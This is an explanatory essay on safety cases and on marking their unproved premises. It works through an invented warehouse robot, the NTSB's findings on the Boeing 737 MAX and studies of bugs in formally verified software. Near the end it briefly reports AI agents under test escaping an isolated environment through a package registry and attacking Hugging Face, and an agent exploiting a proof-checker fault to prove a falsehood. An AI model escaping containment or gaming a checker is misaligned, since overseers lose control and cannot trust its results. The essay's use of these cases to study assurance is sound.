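# How safety arguments should label and isolate their unverified premises

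## What a safety case claims and where unproved premises enter

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to license an aircraft or start up a reactor, and someone else reviews it before a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a developer could follow the rules without assessing its system thoroughly. The reader of a safety case instead presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

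Nuclear power, aviation, defence and autonomous vehicles all use safety cases, and interest has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they create a false sense of assurance.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. International standard 15026 uses the broader term because the same structure can support a claim about security or reliability. Its vocabulary part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim". The argument has to rest on tangible evidence and hold in a given context.

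In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property of the system. "The robot stops before it touches a person" is a claim, but "the robot is well designed" is too vague to be one. Evidence is data, such as test results, inspection records, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. It usually has several layers, in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, and those on still smaller ones, until the reasoning reaches evidence or stops without it.

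A premise is any statement from which a step of the argument draws its conclusion. An unverified premise, or assumption, is a premise that no formal proof in the case establishes, though it may have a good deal of evidence behind it. Some specialists use "assumption" more narrowly. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reserves the word for claims that the developer has explicitly designated as assumptions, which would exclude a claim that rests on test results.

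Assumptions have never had one fixed place in a safety case, so a reader who wants to know what a case takes for granted may have to look in four places. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), a withdrawn edition of the part on assurance cases, listed "explicit assumptions" next to evidence among the contents of an assurance case. The 2025 vocabulary puts them inside the "assurance argument", the part of the case that links evidence and assumptions to the claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which sets the current rules for structure, gives each item of evidence its own assumptions. It also allows the context of a claim to include "basic assumptions" that many cases in a field share, much as mathematicians share axioms. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of the case.

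### What a formal proof adds

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a specification. The specification precisely states the property to be proved.

Proof is attractive because it can cover every run of the model at once, whereas a test covers only the case tested. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will survive the same number again is only about one half, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft have to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft certification therefore doesn't rely on testing alone. Engineers start with good reasons to expect few or no critical faults, which makes the same test hours much stronger evidence.

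Proofs of this kind exist for real control problems. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, modelled a robot's decisions to brake, accelerate or steer together with the equations of its motion, and proved in a theorem prover called KeYmaera that the robot avoids collisions. They proved several properties of increasing strength:

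- Static safety: the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- Passive safety: obstacles may move as they like, up to a known top speed, and the robot never collides with one while it is itself moving. If something runs into the robot after it has stopped, the property still holds.
- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid it. For this the proof needs a bound on how hard the obstacles can brake and another on how quickly they react.

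The stronger the guarantee, the more the proof has to take for granted about everyone else on the floor.

All of these theorems are about the model. Formal verification finds the bugs in a model or shows that it has none, but Mitsch and colleagues state explicitly that it cannot show whether the model is realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who said that one can at best prove that a program satisfies a formal specification; mathematics cannot establish whether the specification does anything useful. For example, a robot that provably stops before it touches a person may still throw its load at them when it brakes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out more generally that only a proof can settle a statement about every possible case, and that even then the remaining risk moves elsewhere.

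In a safety case, a formal proof supports particular claims, and the rest of the argument needs other support. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the mathematics outside the argument and bring in only its result, as evidence for a claim such as "this source code satisfies this specification". They would add further claims about why the tools deserve trust.

### A robot in a warehouse

The running example, including its numbers, is invented. A robot carries goods around a warehouse where people also work, and it must stop before it touches a person. Its controller caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second. A neural network detects people while they are still at least 2.0 metres away. The brakes act within 0.4 seconds of a detection and then slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second every second.

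The stopping distance has two parts. During the delay the robot keeps moving at speed v for a time t and covers v × t. It then brakes with deceleration a and covers v² / (2a) before it stands still. At the limits this gives:

- distance during the delay: 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 m
- braking distance: 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m
- total: 1.35 m

The network detects the person at 2.0 m, so the robot stops with 0.65 m to spare. Calculating the stopping distance at the limits is enough, because a lower speed, a shorter delay or harder braking can only shorten it.

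A machine has checked the arithmetic showing that the stopping distance is at most 1.35 m for any speed, delay and deceleration within the stated bounds. It has also checked that no path through the controller code commands a speed above the 1.5 m/s cap. Four other premises are unproved. The last column of the table gives the point at which each of them, failing alone, would use up the whole margin.

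| Statement | Standing | Margin gone when |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic gives a stopping distance of at most 1.35 m | Proved | – |
| The controller code caps speed at 1.5 m/s | Proved | – |
| The network detects a person at 2.0 m or more | Not proved | Detection comes at only 1.35 m |
| The delay before braking is at most 0.4 s | Not proved | The delay reaches about 0.83 s |
| Deceleration is at least 1.5 m/s² | Not proved | Deceleration falls to about 0.80 m/s² |
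| A person in the path stands still and does not step in closer than 2.0 m | Not proved | The person walks towards the robot at about 0.46 m/s, or steps in at 1.35 m |

The delay could double, or the brakes could lose nearly half their deceleration, without exceeding the 0.65 m margin. The margin leaves much less room for the person to move. The robot takes 1.4 seconds to stop (0.4 of delay and 1.0 of braking), and someone walking towards it at an ordinary pace covers far more than 0.65 m in that time.

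Errors in the premises can also add up. A delay of 0.6 seconds alone gives a stopping distance of 1.65 m, and a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² alone gives about 1.73 m. In either case the robot stops in time. With both errors it needs about 2.03 m and hits the person, although an engineer who checked the premises one at a time would have found each error tolerable.

One could replace the premise that people stand still with a weaker one, as Mitsch and colleagues do when they go from stationary to moving obstacles. If people may approach at up to 1.2 m/s, a person covers up to 1.68 m while the robot stops, so the network has to detect people at more than 3.03 m. The new premise is easier to believe, but nobody has proved it either, and it makes the network's requirement harder to meet.

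### Proved, supported, or taken as true

"Not proved" covers two quite different situations.

Some premises are supported by tests or expert judgement. An engineer can time the delay over thousands of stops, or load the robot and brake it on the warehouse floor. Engineers can also test the detection range, though never with every posture, coat and lighting condition. Such tests can justify a lot of confidence, but they leave some cases untried. Proofs about neural networks exist, but they cover much narrower statements than "detects people".

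Other premises are assumed, such as that a person in the robot's path stands still. Nothing in the robot's design ensures this. The premise might come from a rule in the staff handbook, or it might be there because the calculation is easier when only the robot moves.

The safety claim for a single component can rest partly on tests and partly on an unproved premise. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, consider a warehouse system that detects workers with an infrared camera. Its supplier can test it and claim that it correctly reports whether a worker is in a certain area. But the claim assumes that the worker's body heat reaches the camera through their clothing, which no other component can guarantee. The assumption therefore becomes a restriction on use, perhaps a rule about clothing, that the warehouse operator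 must enforce.

### Valid and sound

The standard adopts logicians' terms for two ways an argument can be good. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true.

If the six statements in the table are true, the robot stops before it touches the person, so the argument is valid. A reader can confirm this without seeing the robot. If a spill on the floor halves the deceleration to 0.75 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 1.5 m, the total stopping distance rises to 2.1 m, and the robot hits someone it detected at exactly the distance the argument assumes. The argument is still valid, but it is no longer sound because its premise about deceleration is false.

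The standard's definition calls for a sound argument, so a document with one false premise fails it, however careful the reasoning, and readers may be unable to tell. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that fallible people cannot know their premises to be true. They ask instead for what philosophers call indefeasible belief, which means that the developers have looked for every credible doubt, have answered or openly accepted each one, and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

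Published work differs on whether every step of a safety case has to be strictly valid. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), many steps are "inductive", meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby's later work with Bloomfield is stricter. If the premises merely suggest the conclusion, either the step is a fallacy or a premise is missing. For example, "the network detected everyone in our tests at 2.0 m" does not by itself guarantee that "the network detects people at 2.0 m". The step becomes valid if we add the premise that whatever the network can do in the tests it can also do in the warehouse. Adding this premise doesn't reduce the doubt, but it states the assumption explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it. That seems a good reason to prefer the strict rule for anyone who wants to know what a case takes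 on trust, even though real arguments are rarely written this way.

However, an argument's validity does not show which of its premises have been proved. Rushby asked whether logic should treat assumptions differently from the other claims that support a step, and concluded that the difference is small because the conclusion depends on all of them being true. Some claims do make sense only if an assumption holds. For example, "x divided by y is greater than 3" means nothing if y is zero. The robot's argument depends on both the machine-checked speed cap and the assumption that the person is motionless, and a reader who sees only the inference cannot tell which one has been proved. The developer has to add something to the argument to show the difference, such as a label in one of the notations that engineers have devised for marking assumptions.

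## Deciding whether unproved premises should be marked

Labels on every unproved premise make a safety case longer and take work to keep up to date. The main reason to add them is that every proof is conditional. The theorem about the warehouse robot has the form "if speed, delay and deceleration stay within these bounds, the robot stops within 1.35 m". People can easily repeat only the conclusion, and a reader who never sees the conditions will think the proof covers more than it does.

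Some of the conditions aren't even in the theorem. Kang and Kim list four things that have to be true before a safety proof guarantees anything about a deployed system:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only genuine proofs.
- The logical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction in it.
- The formal definition of "safe" matches what people mean by safe.
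- The model in the proof matches the system that people actually use.

The proof depends on all four and establishes none of them.

Marking also helps a reviewer notice a premise such as "a person in the path stands still" and ask why anyone believes it. The developer can make somebody, such as the warehouse manager, responsible for checking from time to time whether it still holds. In a large case, the author of one part may rely on a claim that a colleague wrote in another, so Rushby wants authors to state the assumptions behind a claim where they define it and to check them again wherever someone uses it.

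Unmarked premises can go out of date without anyone noticing. Adler and Klaes point out that existing safety standards rest on the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple and don't adapt much to the situation, which is no longer true of many autonomous machines. An auditor can still check every document such a standard requires. But the standard contains no explicit argument for why producing those documents makes a machine safe, so the auditor has no stated premise to reject when the assumption fails.

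### The dry floor

Suppose that the robot's engineers measured its braking on a dry floor and wrote in the safety case that "deceleration is at least 1.5 m/s²", but didn't record that the floor was dry. Water then leaks onto the floor and halves the deceleration to 0.75 m/s². As in the earlier spill example, the robot now needs 2.10 m to stop, so it hits a person detected at 2.0 m, at about 0.39 m/s. No step of the proof is wrong, because the theorem covers only decelerations of 1.5 m/s² or more.

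A manager who knew that the 1.5 m/s cap depended on a dry floor could simply have lowered it to 1.2 m/s until someone mopped up. At that speed, the robot stops within 1.44 m even on the wet floor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A similar problem occurred in the safety assessment of a real aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX 8. One operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. While the investigations continued, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed one of the aircraft's control functions and published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

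The function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), worked when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

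Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It classed this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brings weaker safety requirements. The classification depended on pilots responding in time. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about them:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
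- Counteracting it doesn't take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing made the same assumptions for flight control systems on all its models. These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had included the assumption of immediate action in its own flight-testing guide.

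Boeing then had pilots assess the hazard in a flight simulator. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. Boeing explained that it was studying the response to this movement, whatever the cause. It therefore didn't simulate a faulty sensor or the other warnings a faulty sensor sets off.

On both accident flights a sensor reading was wrong, and the crews also got those other warnings. The control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, the automatic nose-down movements then occurred more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few. A different crew had experienced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, switched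 it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and didn't match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots, and it made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that might accompany such a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The FAA should require the same of the makers of all other US-certified transport aircraft, and notify foreign regulators. It should also develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then write those methods into its rules and re-examine the assumptions its guidance already allowed. The last two recommendations were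 to set design standards for systems that help pilots see which alert to deal with first, and to require such systems on transport aircraft.

The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. Its report is evidence about the safety assessment but doesn't fully explain the crashes.

The FAA had published the assumption that pilots respond promptly. But in Boeing's tests, pilots had assessed a moving stabiliser with nothing else going wrong, and the NTSB found no mention of other alerts in the stabiliser assessment it reviewed. A label that read only "assumed: pilots respond promptly" would probably have changed little, because readers also needed to know the conditions under which the assumption had been checked.

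### Objections to marking

The same case supports the objection that marking a premise as an "assumption" can excuse people from looking for evidence. The FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots respond appropriately to failures. This permission depended partly on manufacturers showing that their controls and warnings minimised crew errors, but the NTSB found no clear direction from the FAA about multiple alerts.

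Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) would close this loophole by treating an assumption as one more claim that needs evidence. For example, if a developer argues that a test process is sound because it has none of three possible problems, the developer also needs something like a hazard analysis to show that there are no other problems. During development they would allow a placeholder claim meaning "something missing here", whose lack of evidence reminds everyone of the gap. This seems a good answer as long as reviewers refuse to accept placeholders in the finished case. Without such a rule, a label probably does make it easier to leave work undone.

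A plain split between "proved" and "not proved" also lumps well-tested premises, such as the robot's braking delay, together with bare assumptions, such as the motionless person. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing the evidence for each claim by asking how well it discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

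P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more wherever it drives, and it has passed 500 braking tests on a dry floor. The chance of passing those tests might be 0.95 whether the claim is true or is false because wet floors are slippery, so the measure is zero. If the engineers also test on wet floors, and a robot that brakes too weakly there would have only a 0.05 chance of passing, the measure rises to (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90. Boeing's simulator sessions were weak evidence in the same way, because they could have gone equally well whether or not pilots could cope with the other alerts.

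Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. The objection is a reason to record the strength of the evidence next to the label, in words or numbers, rather than to drop the label.

Another worry is that a busy reviewer may find a case with 200 marked assumptions no clearer than a case with none. The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and delayed their responses, and it asked for systems that point pilots to the most urgent action. Reviewers have more time than pilots, but it makes sense to guide them too, by listing first the premises with the smallest margin for error. For the robot, that means starting with the premise about the person who might walk towards it.

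### Graydon's criticism of formal arguments

Marking unproved premises separates what a machine has checked from what it hasn't, which can make the checked part look more important than it is. Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher now at NASA, made the best-known criticism of this kind. His *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) surveyed twenty papers that proposed writing all or part of an assurance argument in a formal notation, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that doing so helps.

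His example of what can go wrong is a short program about the fictional Desert Bank. Its premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers. The computer correctly derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but a proof checker can't catch the mistake because it processes only the form of an argument.

Graydon also revisited a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who had found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments, including 16 cases of giving the wrong reasons for a claim and 10 of misleading language. None was strictly a fault of logical form, which is the kind a proof checker is good at finding. Formal notation also has the drawback that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not be able to read it.

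Rushby had argued for formal notation in earlier papers that Graydon's survey covers. He suggested that if a machine checks the logic, experts can spend their time on the parts that need judgement, and they can remove a premise to see where the proof fails. He presented the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing. Security researchers Haley and colleagues proposed a formal outer argument with informal arguments supporting each of its premises. They thought that writing the formal part first reveals which facts about the world matter. Some of their industrial partners wanted to skip the formal part, and Graydon objected that Haley and colleagues never explained why the outer argument had to be formal. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) still described it as unclear whether formal arguments deserve more confidence.

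Most of this criticism doesn't apply to marking, since a developer can label a premise in plain English without losing readers. Graydon does object that rewording a premise to make an argument strictly valid only moves the uncertainty. If "we looked for hazards adequately" becomes "we have identified all hazards", the same doubt remains. He's right, but as with the strict rule about valid steps, the doubt is now in a sentence that a reviewer can challenge.

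However, he warns that it isn't enough to review only the informal parts of a partly formal argument. For instance, a formal premise might state how long a task takes, but the engineers may have measured that time while wrongly assuming that nothing ever interrupts the task. Reviewers have to see how the argument uses the premise before they can tell whether the false assumption matters. Marks should therefore help reviewers decide where to look first, without persuading them to skip the rest.

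### Whether marking helps reviewers

No published experiment seems to compare reviewers who read a case with marked assumptions to reviewers who read the same case with the assumptions unmarked. The available evidence is indirect. In the interview study *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), a safety analyst reported that documenting an argument makes you "start realizing all the questions in your mind". In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues drew on 46 papers to design a standard record for doubts about a safety case. The record includes the assumptions behind each doubt and the events that should prompt someone to revisit it. They tried it on two case studies and left user studies for later.

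Even if marking premises seemed to work, it would be hard to tell why. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, discuss the many case studies in which engineers found errors by rewriting requirements formally. The precise notation might explain this, but so might the extra effort, the engineers' expertise, or simply writing the requirements out a second time. Similarly, if a team finds a bad premise while labelling its safety case, rereading the case may have helped more than the label.

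Graydon's proposed experiments on formal notation would be easy to adapt. Researchers could plant false premises in a safety case, mark the assumptions in half of the copies, and measure how many of the planted errors each group of reviewers finds and how long it takes. Until someone does this, the argument for marking rests on reasoning and on accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes.

### Which premises deserve a mark

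A premise deserves its own mark if the safety case doesn't prove it and it could plausibly fail badly enough to make the safety claim false. Strong evidence isn't a reason to omit the mark. For example, a robot's stopping delay may have been measured over thousands of stops, but a software update could still lengthen it.

Under this rule, the stopping-distance calculation's assumption of a level floor needs a mark. On a downward ramp, gravity works against the brakes, and a slope of about 4 degrees cuts a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² to roughly 0.80 m/s², which uses up the whole margin. Warehouses have ramps like that. The calculation also ignores air resistance, but that premise doesn't need a mark because air resistance only helps the robot stop.

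A safety argument should also mark the conditions of a test when the system will run outside them. For example, the claim "Deceleration is at least 1.5 m/s²" should include the words "measured on a dry, level floor".

A safety case can list the premises that every proof shares in a single entry. Kang and Kim note that mathematicians don't re-examine the proof checker, the underlying theory or the definitions for each new theorem. The entry is still needed, because such premises sometimes fail. The developers of Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, recently fixed three faults reported by OpenAI, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to prove a falsehood in two different ways. The definition of "safe" is usually specific to the system, so it needs its own mark. So does the premise that the model matches the deployed system. Kang and Kim think security arguments can never treat this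 premise as background, because attackers will test it.

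## Finding the premises that a case leaves unstated

Developers can only mark the premises they have noticed, and they easily overlook ones that seem too obvious to write down. Searching in a fixed order helps. A team can start with the proofs and ask what must be true for each one to apply to the real system, then challenge the rest of the argument step by step, and finally check the kinds of places where other people's proofs have failed.

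### Four questions about every proof

The four conditions that Kang and Kim attach to a safety proof also work as a checklist: the checker is sound, the theory is consistent, the definitions match what people meant, and the model matches the deployed system.

A checker is sound if it accepts only genuine proofs. No number of correct verdicts can establish this, because it must hold for every proof the checker could ever be given. The proof being checked can't establish it either, because a faulty checker might have wrongly accepted that proof. Checkers do have faults, as the Lean bugs showed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers look for them by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. It also exposed soundness bugs in major commercial tools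 that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. A team can reduce the risk of accepting a faulty proof by running the proof through a second, independently written checker.

The logical theory behind the proof has to be consistent, because anyone who could derive a contradiction in it could derive anything, including a false safety claim. If the proved claim is that something bad never happens, consistency is also enough to make it true. If the theory proved that a program never breaks a rule, but the program broke it on some run, the steps of that run could be turned into a proof of the violation, and the theory would be inconsistent. A proof inside the theory can't establish that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would also "prove" its own consistency, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own. In practice, consistency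 is probably the least worrying of the four questions, because every proof in the theory shares this premise and logicians have studied it for about a century.

The definitions are a more likely source of error. A machine can check that a theorem follows from a formal definition of "safe", but people have to judge whether the definition matches what they meant. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build verified software, includes an audit of its own formal specifications. In one project, the auditors disproved seven specifications because each left out a condition on the inputs. Part of the repair was to add a length condition that neighbouring specifications already had. Comparing similar definitions is therefore an easy way to find a missing premise.

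Somebody still has to compare the model with the deployed system, because no proof about the model can show whether the system can do anything that the model can't. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One component of the environment, a registry for fetching software packages, had limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment on the understanding that the registry only fetched packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same understanding would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

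### Challenging each step with defeaters

Most of a safety case isn't a proof, so the team also needs a way to question its tests, its reasoning and its assumptions. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby use two types from philosophy:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If the warehouse robot's log shows a stop at only 1.2 m/s², this rebuts the claim that it always brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more.
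- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't justify the claim, which may still be true. For example, the engineers may have run all the braking tests with new tyres.

Undercutting defeaters are the more useful type for finding unstated premises. The doubt about tyres shows that the argument relied on the premise that worn tyres brake as well as new ones.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets a reviewer attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even one that reads only "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates the defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, and the team can't call the case complete.

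The engineers would investigate the doubt about tyres in a small argument beneath it. If tests show that worn tyres brake at 1.3 m/s², the engineers have sustained the defeater and must change the robot or the safety case. If the effect is small enough, they may instead accept it openly as a residual risk. If the worn tyres brake at 1.7 m/s², the engineers have refuted the defeater and the main argument stands. They can keep the record for later reviewers who raise the same doubt.

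A sustained defeater normally makes the claim unsupported rather than false. For example, a gap in the tyre tests doesn't show that the brakes are weak. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which states the precise opposite of the claim, so the claim is false if the defeater is true.

Their software treats each step of the argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. They considered having reviewers tick a box for each sound step, but preferred defeaters because a reviewer can use one to record what is wrong. The disadvantage is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one that five reviewers read and accepted. A team using this method should probably also record who has reviewed each step.

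Developers who want their system approved aren't the best people to think of reasons not to approve it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but it may also raise many irrelevant ones, especially if it doesn't look at the original argument.

### Common kinds of defeater

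A list of common defeaters can help reviewers who don't know where to start. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched for published safety arguments, mainly from 2004 to 2024. Many of the papers they found contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. In the table, the doubts about drones are theirs and the questions about the robot are invented.

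| Category | Doubt about a drone | Question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | It receives a signal on the ground, but that doesn't mean it will in the air | Does detecting everyone in the tests mean detecting everyone? |
| Context of use | Someone has configured the battery monitor wrongly, so it gives false readings | Does the wheel-speed sensor read correctly? |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests didn't include turbulence | Did the braking tests include worn tyres? |
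| Requirements | The diagnostics don't cover the communications system | Does "safe" cover a load that slides off? |
| Structure of the system | The transmitter has no backup | Could one electrical fault disable both the network and the brakes? |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio | Could someone raise the speed cap? |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector | What has nobody thought of? |

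Six arguments are a small sample, and the categories overlap. The taxonomy also doesn't show which kinds of defeater are most common or most dangerous. Gohar and colleagues warn that reviewers who stick to the categories may miss new kinds of problem, and they haven't yet tested whether the taxonomy helps people. It seems best for reviewers to write down their own doubts before consulting it.

### Where earlier proofs failed

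Past failures give a better idea of where to look first. The classic study is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers at once, and the three in the study, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of the same data on different machines. All three were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

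| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the verified program and its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The interface code handles tasks such as reading from the network and writing to disk. Verdi's server relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when the read returned only part. Verdi also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. These were ordinary programming mistakes, but each broke a premise of the proof.

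IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The program had code to prevent repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Other teams can also break a program on purpose and check whether the proof fails. If it still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement.

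The most alarming bugs were in IronFleet's tools. If the prover, the program that searches for proofs, crashed, the build tool reported that verification had succeeded, even for plainly wrong programs. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in how the systems carried out their complicated protocols for keeping the copies in agreement, and found none. This is good evidence that verification works on the parts it covers. However, they concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Developers have since fixed many of the bugs that the study found outside these protocols.

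*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. For example, one specification contained a wrong constant.

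Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of libcrux's developers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026) that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi disputes this in a preprint last revised in June. They may partly be disagreeing about what "verified" means, since code can correctly follow a specification that is itself wrong.

Bhargavan says that in nine years of HACL*, an older library he worked on, most of the bugs users found were in the unverified interface code. That code was only about 1,800 lines long, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Developers also twice found mistakes in the high-level specifications.

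A case can also leave a premise unstated when it relies on a proof about translated code. The hax tool, which libcrux's developers use, translates Rust programs into F*, a language suited to proofs, so the proof is about the translation. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines the tool's 35 stages and reports that some distort the program's meaning. Any proof that uses such a tool needs the premise that the translated program behaves like the original.

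These studies cover only a few systems, so the exact proportions may not carry over to robots. Even so, a team with limited time should start with the code and devices that connect the proved part to everything else.

### The robot's wheel-speed sensor

According to the robot's safety case, its controller code provably caps the speed at 1.5 m/s. The machine-checked proof shows only that the code never *commands* a higher speed. The stopping distance depends on the robot's actual speed, which the controller measures with a sensor that counts wheel turns. If the sensor reads low, the controller keeps adding power until the reading matches the command, and the robot drives faster than 1.5 m/s even though the code does exactly what was proved.

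So the argument has a fifth unproved premise, that the wheel-speed sensor reads correctly. All three searches lead to it. The premise covers a gap between the model and the deployed robot, and the sensor connects the proved code to the outside world. An incorrect reading is also a defeater, similar to one that Gohar and colleagues give for a drone, whose battery has enough charge "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

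Suppose the software assumes a wheel 20 cm across and a mechanic fits one of 25 cm. Each turn now takes the robot 25% further, so when the sensor reads 1.5 m/s the true speed is 1.875 m/s. The stopping distance becomes:

- distance during the delay: 1.875 × 0.4 = 0.75 m
- braking distance: 1.875² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.17 m
- total: about 1.92 m

The robot stops with 8 cm to spare instead of 65 cm. The margin is gone entirely once the sensor reads about 22% low.

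As with the other premises about the robot, a smaller error can cause a collision if something else is wrong too. If the sensor reads 10% low and the deceleration has also fallen to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs about 2.06 m to stop, so it hits a person detected at 2.0 m.

The developers should reword the proved claim as "the controller never commands more than 1.5 m/s" and add the sensor's accuracy to the list of unproved premises. A reader can then see that the claim about the robot's true speed depends on that accuracy.

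### When to stop searching

A search for unstated premises could go on forever, so the team needs to know when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasible belief lets the team stop once it is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

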